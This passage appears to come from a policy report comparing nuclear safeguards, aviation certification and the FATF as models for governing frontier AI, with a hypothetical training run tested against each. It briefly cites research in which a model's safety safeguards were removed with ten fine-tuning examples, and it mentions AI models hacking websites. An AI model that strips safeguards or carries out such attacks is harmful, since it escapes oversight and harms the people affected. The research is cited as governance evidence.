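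Iran's case then proceeded on two tracks. On the first, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. The UN's record of a later Security Council meeting dates their return to 27 September 2025. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Russia and China maintain that the procedure was invalid and that the sanctions have expired.

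Snapback kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it did not remove the obstacles to applying them. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions had not met in the following year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. China and Russia rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that was supposed to investigate violations. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, despite 11 votes in favour (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)). The sanctions can still have an effect because governments that accept them can apply them through national law, but the UN has no working body to check compliance.

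On the second track, the Board had to decide when to report its finding. The statute provides that it "shall" report but sets no deadline, and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that the Board put the report off three times. The Board voted to report on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, with Russia, China and Niger against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered action by the Council unlikely. At a Council meeting in October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, appealed to Iran for access, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because of the veto.

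By November, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never visited, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

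Iran argues in a note to the Board that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime (Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026)). An American diplomat told the Security Council in September that security concerns were no excuse, since IAEA inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout the war there (Arab News). In late November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

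Iran also objects that the purpose of inspections is to find out how much damage the bombs did, as Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس* reported after an earlier Board vote in November 2025. The claim is self-serving, but an enemy can learn something about a target from an inspection report. A government might hesitate to show inspectors the layout of its largest data centre for the same reason.

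### North Korea's way out

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples did not match the amount of plutonium it had declared. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect and reached a deal with the United States the following year. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and declared in January 2003 that it could leave almost at once, since it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

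The Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no significant action until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. It imposed sanctions within a week of the test. A panel of UN experts later monitored the sanctions for 14 years, until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, by which time North Korea had a nuclear arsenal.

The NPT allows a member to leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iranian members of parliament had registered ten proposals to do so by October 2026 (UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*). In November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran was still a member then.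 The clause is weak because a country can join, build up skills and equipment under the treaty's protection, and keep them when it leaves. An AI treaty with the same clause would let a country import chips as a member, withdraw with three months' notice, and then train whatever it liked.

### What governments keep under their control

The Board has 35 seats. The outgoing Board gives a seat to each of the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced country in any region not represented among those ten. The IAEA's general conference elects the other 22. These rules practically guarantee seats to the leading nuclear countries, but most decisions need only a simple majority and no country has a veto. Russia and China voted against the resolutions on Iran in June 2024, June 2025, November 2025 and September 2026, and lost each time.

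The permanent members recovered control in the Security Council. A majority of the agency's board can formally find that a country has broken the rules, but any permanent member can block punishment by the Council. The finding still has some value if the Council does not act, because individual governments can use it to justify their own sanctions. For a country under a permanent member's protection, however, the main consequence may be damage to its reputation.

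The inspected country also has a kind of veto. Until June 2025, the IAEA could state Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. In November 2026, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), because Iran no longer let it use the same methods.

### The suppliers' club and India

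In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven exporting countries began the London meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 members. It is not based on a treaty and has no formal link to the UN. Its members agree on guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export laws. In 1992, they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that place all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection.

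India has never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons, so the rule excluded it. The United States wanted closer relations with India and asked the group for an exemption. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other members resisted but gave way after heavy American pressure, and the group agreed to the exemption on 6 September 2008. France and Russia, which both had reactors to sell, signed agreements with India within months.

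In return, India placed more of its civilian reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test. Still, the group had made an exception for the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, and the members with the most to gain had pushed for it. Pakistan received no exemption, but China went on to build more reactors there, claiming that an older contract covered them. Other members objected but could not stop it.

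This is good evidence that the group bends its rules for its strongest members, but weaker evidence that one government controls it. China has blocked India's application for full membership since 2016 despite American support, so the United States evidently does not control the group. The consensus rule protects powerful objectors much better than small ones, because a small member usually needs something else from the government pressuring it. A suppliers' group for AI chips would probably have the same problem, with even fewer influential members.

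### The time between finding and punishment

| File | Board finds a breach | Board reports it to the Council | Council imposes sanctions in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 12 February 2003 | Same day | 14 October 2006, after 1,340 days and a nuclear test |
| Iran, first referral | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006, 133 days later | 23 December 2006, 455 days after the finding |
| Iran, second referral | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026, 454 days later | None by late November 2026 |

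Iran's second case took as long to reach the Council as the first had taken to result in sanctions. These delays are counted from the finding, so they exclude the years of investigation before it.

Some of this delay was useful. In 2005 and 2006, it gave European governments time to negotiate and to win over Russia and China, and the Council adopted the first sanctions unanimously. In the later case, neither country was won over despite the delay. A single body that both inspected and punished would avoid the handover from the agency to the Council, but its members would still have to agree. The division of labour probably explains only part of the delay, most of which came from disagreement among the major powers.

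Such delays are bearable because nuclear programmes usually take years. But a company could complete the 116-day test run almost four times in the 454 days between the Board's second finding on Iran and its report.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the NPT and the IAEA are one of the clearest precedents for AI because they form a system in which countries agree on rules, verify compliance and enforce them. The cases of Iran and North Korea are better evidence of agreement and verification than of enforcement. There are also doubts about whether inspectors could check AI as they check uranium.

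Uranium can be weighed and can't be copied, so inspectors can check whether any is missing. If Iran's stock was enough for ten weapons, each needed about 44 kg, and a gap of that size in the accounts would be alarming. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. An employee could copy them onto a pocket-sized drive and leave the original in place for inspectors to find. Ideas are even harder to contain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first bombs.

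Defenders reply that inspectors should count chips instead of models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a body similar to the IAEA, supported by hardware that can prove what it has run. It cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, so there are few places to inspect. Smuggling is a problem, but how serious it is depends on its scale. Gomes mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, which would need almost six years to complete the run at the speed assumed in the test case.

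This reply is convincing about training a model, but much less so about running or modifying one afterwards. A few thousand chips are plenty to run a stolen model, and modifying one takes even fewer. Gomes himself cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. The Bushehr reactor runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while a weapon needs about 90%, so an inspector can usually tell a power programme from a bomb programme by measuring enrichment. The same AI model can help a student with chemistry and a terrorist with a poison. Defenders could answer that the nuclear line is also blurred, since uranium at 60% is a short technical step from weapons grade, and that rules can draw a similar line in computation. The EU's AI Act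 already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the computation in the test run, has high-impact capabilities. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas enrichment is directly related to what makes uranium dangerous.

Critics also point out that private companies build frontier AI, while the NPT binds governments. This difference should not be overstated, because nuclear safeguards also cover private companies. Private utilities in Japan admit IAEA inspectors because Japanese law requires it, and two German energy companies are part-owners of Urenco, which enriches uranium in several countries. Trade secrets have not prevented inspection at Urenco either. In the early 1980s, governments, operators and inspectors agreed on short-notice visits to centrifuge halls that limited what inspectors could learn about the machines. AI companies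 could accept something similar. The greater difference is in expertise. Governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves and could supply the IAEA with people who understood them, whereas much of the equivalent knowledge about frontier AI is inside the companies.

The analogy is therefore most useful for large training runs at known sites, and proposals for a chip agreement modelled on the NPT apply it to these runs. It is of little use for dealing with copied weights or decisions to release a model.

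### The test case under an exact copy

Suppose governments copied the whole nuclear arrangement for AI. State A, where the company is based, is a recognised AI power with a veto in the Security Council. State B, which hosts the data centre, and state C, where the customers are, have neither that status nor a veto.

| Question | Who decides | Result for the test run |
|---|---|---|
| May B have the chips? | Exporting countries, under a suppliers' group's guidelines | B gets 100,000 chips if it accepts inspections |
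| May the training start? | B's national regulator | No international approval |
| Who inspects? | The agency | Inspectors check B's declared chips and how the company uses them |
| May the company release the model? | National authorities in A, B and C | No international approval, including for internal use |
| Who can order a stop? | B, or the Security Council | A can veto an order from the Council |
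| Who hears appeals? | An arbitration tribunal, for states only | The company cannot appeal |

The suppliers' group has the best chance of preventing the run, because it acts before the chips arrive. Once training has started, the arrangement is too slow to stop it. If B turns inspectors away on day 20, a Board that meets quarterly might take up the matter on day 60 and ask B to cooperate. At its next meeting, around day 150, it could find B in non-compliance. By then the run would have ended, on day 116, and the company could have copied the weights to A.

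B would also have trouble contesting that finding, because the standard IAEA safeguards agreement sends disputes to arbitration but excludes Board findings that the agency cannot rule out diversion.

The company could avoid most of this by building the data centre in A. As a recognised power, A would have no duty to admit inspectors, just as the five nuclear powers have none under the NPT. Copying the NPT exactly would give companies a reason to train their most capable models in the countries the agency had the least power to inspect.

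The treaty could be improved by borrowing from snapback and making permission to operate large clusters expire every 30 days unless inspectors confirmed that they had access. A refusal on day 20 would then halt the test run by day 50 at the latest without a vote, provided that B obeyed or the chips had a mechanism that stopped them when the permission ran out. A would also have to give up its exemption, which none of the five nuclear powers has done.

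## Aviation and jurisdictional certification: international standards, national licences

ICAO's safety auditors check whether each government can supervise its own airlines and airports, whereas IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants themselves. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system like ICAO's for frontier AI, called jurisdictional certification. An international body would set minimum standards and certify countries, those countries would license companies, and certified countries would restrict trade with the rest. Aviation's experience with failing national regulators provides some evidence of how well this would work.

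### How civil aviation divides the work

More than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to agree on rules for international flights. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The two never settled this, and governments still negotiate landing rights mostly in bilateral deals. But the delegates agreed on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, and they created ICAO to oversee them.

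ICAO keeps its standards in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that does not follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the council has amended the standard. A single country can therefore opt out of a standard without blocking it for the others.

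National authorities approve aircraft designs, license pilots and permit airlines to operate. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that interpreting and implementing ICAO standards is a sovereign responsibility of states. According to Impactpool's *ICAO*, a profile on a jobs site, the organisation is "not an international aviation regulator" and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route. Countries usually accept one another's certificates. Chinese law, for example, recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

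ICAO then checks the national authorities through its *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, which assesses whether a state has a working system of safety oversight. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 member states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. It publishes each country's score in its *Safety Audit Results*. Publicity seems to give governments a reason to improve. African Pilot (2026) reported that an audit in 2023 found 53 shortcomings at Nigeria's airports, and that the country had raised its overall score from 70.23% to 91.45% by April 2026, against a global average of 70.4%. ICAO also organises help, as when it sent its own staff and experts from four countries to train officials in Kyrgyzstan after an audit there in 2016.

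Other states impose the real penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own checks on whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards, and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if its authority doesn't. Countries can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

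This power is open to abuse. Each country has complete sovereignty over its airspace, as ICAO restated in December 2025. The convention lets countries close areas for military necessity or public safety if they treat all foreign airlines alike and no worse than their own. *Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies* (2022) warns that some governments use security as a pretext for discriminatory restrictions. In 2017, Saudi Arabia and three allies closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft over a political quarrel unrelated to safety.

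### The Boeing 737 MAX

The system relies heavily on the authority in the manufacturer's home country. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not explain it.

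American law lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on its behalf, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile made the flight-control software MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

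Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure. In December, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157.

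China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and before any other national authority. Indonesia followed within hours, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA was still describing the aircraft as airworthy, and grounded it only on 13 March, after Canada had. ICAO had no power to ground it.

This is fairly strong evidence of capture. Boeing had an obvious way to influence the FAA because Boeing's own employees were doing the regulator's work, and a review with experts from nine foreign authorities found signs that the company had put undue pressure on those employees. The FAA also made a series of decisions that are hard to reconcile with its mandate, above all letting the MAX fly after its own analysts' estimate. However, part of the failure was deception. Boeing admitted in 2021 that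 two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and even an honest regulator can make bad decisions if the company controls what it knows.

The other authorities had done little to catch the mistake. European officials had checked selected parts of the design and otherwise relied on the FAA, as their agreement with the United States allowed. Dozens of countries had approved the aircraft, but most of those approvals depended on the FAA's judgement. The other authorities started to act as independent checks only after the second crash.

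Other countries' regulators stayed more independent of the FAA after the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the European agency did so two months later after its own review, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. A law that Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf, penalises supervisors who interfere with them, and requires manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers because it does not have enough engineers to do it all itself. It took back the final sign-off of each new MAX in 2019 and began returning part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

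### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries that have adopted its standards in law and can enforce them. Each country would require three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Threshold suggested in 2023 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| For a model | More than 10^24 FLOP | The developer describes the training, data and hardware in advance and has the risks evaluated; the regulator controls access after release |
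| For a company | A set amount of training computation | Good security and a record of following the rules |
| For a data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 advanced chips | The operator accounts for its chips, turns away unlicensed developers and reports customers who train frontier models |

National regulators would inspect the companies and punish violations. A country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies but would still impose any penalties itself. This would make membership affordable for small states and give other governments more confidence in the results.

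Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to export chips to them. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. The penalty would then apply automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing it. Without such laws, governments that want to punish a violator usually have to organise a joint response, and each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. If a large market left, others might follow, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few such departures could unravel the arrangement.

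The incentive to join depends on how many countries are already members. Suppose the rules cost a company 5% of its revenue. If its home country stays out, the company saves that 5% but loses its sales in certified countries. If those countries account for 40% of its revenue, it will probably lobby its government to join. If they account for only 3%, it's better off if its country stays out. The first members therefore need large markets. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin and that their trade policies would draw in the rest.

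The plan leaves open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN. It could instead be an independent non-profit, like the one that manages internet domain names, or a partnership of governments, companies and civil society, like Gavi. The leading AI states could have reserved seats on its board, as the leading nuclear states do at the IAEA. Industry influence is a concern from the start, because the IAIO would need AI companies' expertise and two of the plan's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

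The main evidence for the plan is the record of similar organisations. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown several thousandfold. But engines, radar and navigation also improved greatly in that time, so the figures do not show how much ICAO contributed. A study by Hoffman and colleagues, which the plan cites, is more relevant. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

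### A club with penalties: the Financial Action Task Force

The international aviation system has nearly universal membership, so the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) may be a better guide to how a small group could start. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, without a treaty and outside the UN. It now has about 40 members but evaluates some 200 jurisdictions, directly or through regional partners, against 40 recommendations. Its evaluators check whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws achieve 11 practical outcomes. The second check matters for AI because a country could copy a template licensing law and never refuse a licence.

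Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst, such as Iran and North Korea, go on a "black list". Members tell their banks to take extra care with blacklisted countries or to limit business with them. Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but banks and investors react anyway. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates have all been on the grey list and carried out reforms to get off it.

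Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that money laundering is hard to measure, so nobody knows how much this compliance reduced it. An AI body could have the same problem, because it could count licensing laws long before it could tell whether they had prevented any accidents.

The FATF has been much gentler with powerful countries. In 2016, its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never put the United States on the grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has still not put Russia on either list, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to. Most of the countries the FATF evaluates are not members and have little say in its standards. If an AI club were built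 this way, state C in the test case would have to follow rules it could not vote on.

### Aviation or nuclear safeguards as the model

The two precedents differ mainly in what international officials inspect and who punishes violations.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Civil aviation | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspection | Nuclear material and sites | National oversight | National oversight; companies on request |
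| Licensing | National regulators | National authorities | National regulators |
| Penalties | Security Council, subject to the veto | Other states, by refusing access | Certified states, by refusing trade |
| Exempt | Five recognised nuclear powers | Military, customs and police aircraft | Military and intelligence AI |

In September 2026, a session of the UN General Assembly produced several competing proposals on AI. An essay published that November argued for an "ICAO for AI" rather than an agency like the IAEA. It argues that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas AI, like aviation, is already part of daily life. It adds that software is too easily copied for nuclear-style verification, and that experts still disagree about whether and when AI will become catastrophically dangerous, so a body that sets ordinary safety rules would have more to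 do in the meantime than one that guards against a disaster.

The essay also recommends copying the bargain the delegates made in Chicago. All countries would work together on safety standards, while smaller groups would handle contentious matters such as export controls. Trager and colleagues would instead use trade restrictions to enforce the safety standards. Separating the standards from trade restrictions would make agreement easier, but there would be no penalty for breaking the standards.

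AI companies might also disclose more failures if they had protections like those in aviation. Aviation investigators work separately from the courts, and pilots and airlines can usually report mistakes and near misses without fear that someone will use the report against them. Regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. But protection from blame would not have given Boeing's pilots a reason to reveal the 737 MAX design change they concealed, because disclosing it would have cost the company money.

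Trager and colleagues prefer the aviation model partly because it limits the spread of secrets. An international inspector who tests a frontier model may learn how the company built it, and some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear know-how. If only national regulators deal with the companies, fewer secrets cross borders. Trager and colleagues also expect national regulators to react faster than an agency that refers cases to the Security Council.

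Aviation differs from AI in that everyone involved wants to avoid crashes, including the manufacturer, whereas a dangerous AI model may be profitable for its developer and harm people in another country. Trager and colleagues themselves write that the great powers agree less about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. *International AI Institutions* says of all such precedents that governments founded these organisations decades ago and are now less willing to create new ones.

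Aviation seems the better precedent for the many ordinary AI models that companies sell across borders, but a weaker one for the few that could do irreversible harm. Regulators learned what was wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX from two crashes and could then ground the remaining aircraft. No regulator could withdraw an open-weight model from use in the same way after its release.

### Lenient regulators, armies, slow standards and great powers

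The MAX raises a problem for a scheme that leaves decisions about companies to their home countries. The IAIO might certify a country that had good laws and a large staff, but whose regulator had grown too close to the country's main AI company. Small countries pose a different risk. Global Governance Institute's *Do You Know What’s in Your Skies?* notes that differences in national capacity can leave loopholes in drone rules, and a company looking for an easy licence could exploit similar gaps in AI rules.

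Defenders can reply that other countries can still make their own checks, as the FAA does and as China did in March 2019. Trager and colleagues allow for this, but warn that extra national checks would make the IAIO's certificate less valuable. The objection therefore seems correct for the first mistake but less so for later ones. Having a second country's regulator test the most dangerous models before release would be better than relying on the home country until something goes wrong.

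The exclusion of military AI is harder to defend. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions across its sample, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. It adds that military rules often go unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. The Chicago Convention makes a similar exception for military aircraft, but a fighter is a different machine from an airliner. AI is harder to separate in this way because an army and a bank can use the same model. A government could take over a training run, call it military and remove it from the scheme.

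The main reply is that arms control takes a long time and civilian rules should not have to wait for it. Companies also develop most frontier AI. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Armies that buy or adapt these companies' models would benefit indirectly from civilian safety rules. This argument is reasonable as long as governments leave development to companies, but governments would have more reason to step in as the technology became more important to their security.

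Standards may also lag behind the technology. In the roughly two years that ICAO needs to adopt one, the company in the test case could complete six consecutive training runs. The plan's threshold of 10^24 FLOP illustrates the problem, since the test case's data centre would reach it in 10^24 / (10^5 × 10^15) = 10^4 seconds, or less than three hours. Trager and colleagues expected that the threshold would need adjusting, and think that a private or mixed organisation could revise its rules faster than a UN agency. They also admit that setting a threshold well requires knowledge of the latest algorithms, which leading states may not want to share. The IAIO could adopt a standard that a leading state recommended without explanation, but its other members would have little reason to trust that standard.

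A great power can put up with trade penalties. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register. ICAO declared a significant safety concern, and the EU banned 21 Russian airlines on safety grounds. The airlines lost access to much of the world but kept flying at home. The United States and China have far larger economies and would be even harder to pressure.

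Both governments have some reason to cooperate, because their companies want foreign customers. The more serious difficulty is that a ban would also hurt the countries imposing it. An airline that gives up a Boeing aircraft can buy an Airbus, but a country that banned American AI might lose its best models and the foreign software that runs on them. Its own businesses would press the government for an exception. The penalty is credible against a small state that hosts data centres, but much less so against a state whose models everybody uses.

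### The test case under jurisdictional certification

Suppose states A, B and C all have certificates. The company needs a licence from A, where it is based. B licenses the data centre and decides whether training may start. The data centre has 100,000 chips, a hundred times the threshold. C decides only whether customers there may buy the finished model.

| | Approval of training in B | Market access in C |
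|---|---|---|
| When | Before the run starts | After day 116 |
| Evidence | Plans, hardware and forecasts of risk | B's certificate and, if C wants them, its own tests |
| Who checks | B's regulator, or the IAIO at B's request | C's regulator |
| Effect of a refusal | The company cannot train in B | The company loses its sales in C but keeps the model |
| Appeal by the company | B's courts | C's courts |

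The company has a right of appeal here that it lacked under the nuclear arrangement, because national courts can normally review national licensing decisions. The IAIO never decides whether to allow the training run or the release.

Suppose that B's regulator stops supervising the data centre on day 20, and the IAIO notices and withdraws B's certificate on day 60. Exporters would stop sending chips to B, but the company already has its 100,000. B's licence remains valid under B's law, so the training can continue until day 116. C would then have to refuse the model because it comes from an uncertified country. The threat of losing C and every other certified market may persuade the company to leave B or lobby for better supervision, but neither the IAIO nor C can order the company to stop training.

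The company could also copy the weights to A and use the model only for its own research. C's market rules wouldn't apply, because the company would be selling nothing. A could forbid this internal use through its own licensing, but if A were a great power that valued the research, it might prefer to allow it.

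## How the work on AI was divided by late 2026

By late 2026, several international bodies were working on AI, but none had inspectors, as the IAEA does, or the power to adopt standards, as ICAO does. Most studied AI, discussed it or helped countries use it. National institutes did most of the official testing, and only national governments, the EU and some American states imposed binding rules on companies.

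### Why the UN got a panel and a dialogue instead of an agency

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, but not an agency. The advisory body thought the most pressing problems were gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, and that lighter arrangements could start to fill them. It thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

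More than 40 UN organisations had already argued for something similar in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), which they wrote partly for the advisory body. They preferred a "networked approach" that builds on existing agencies. They cautioned that AI is decentralised, unlike nuclear energy, shipping or aviation, and that new treaties and institutions develop more slowly than the technology. These points are reasonable, but the organisations also had an obvious interest in recommending that existing agencies do the work.

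Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly set their terms a year later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it.

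The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. All 193 UN members took part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A UN agency that followed its members' wishes might therefore put more effort into spreading AI than into restraining it.

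The second session will take place in New York in May 2027. As Tanner and colleagues note, the Assembly has not authorised any sessions after that, so the Panel could outlast the forum that discusses its findings.

The UN also held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, after AI models had hacked into websites. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025 (Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). The organisers did not intend to negotiate rules at the summit, but Guterres asked governments there to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Oversight would be a new function for the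 UN, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue supervises anyone.

Companies have a more formal role at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In July 2026, it launched a commission of about 44 members that includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so the executives' presence is less worrying than it would be on a body that judged their products. But membership gives them regular access to heads of government.

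### Clubs, networks and China's new organisation

The G7 and the OECD mainly deal with voluntary reporting. In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, and the OECD runs the framework through which companies report on how they follow it. Officials updated the framework in May 2026. The G7 leaders met AI executives over lunch at their summit in Évian the following month, but did not mention the process in their final texts. The process seems to be losing the political attention that a voluntary scheme depends on.

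The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the treaty covers AI systems in general and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models. It also has an exception for national security. A government could therefore comply fully without examining any frontier training run.

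National AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as have the American, British and Canadian institutes, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare testing methods and have run joint tests, but the network has no authority over companies or its members.

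China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, but no member of the G7 or the EU. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement had 38 signatories by August. According to Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, it takes effect on 26 November 2026. The site gives the same date for Russia's acceptance of the agreement, so the agreement's status for other signatories is unclear.

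The most detailed account of WAICO's design comes from Anna Sytnik, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote in the council. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority, which would take 26 votes if all 38 signatories took part. On paper, this is more equal than the IAEA's board or ICAO's council, which favour the most advanced states. China could lose a vote, but it hosts the headquarters and, as the members' main supplier of AI, would have plenty of influence before anyone voted.

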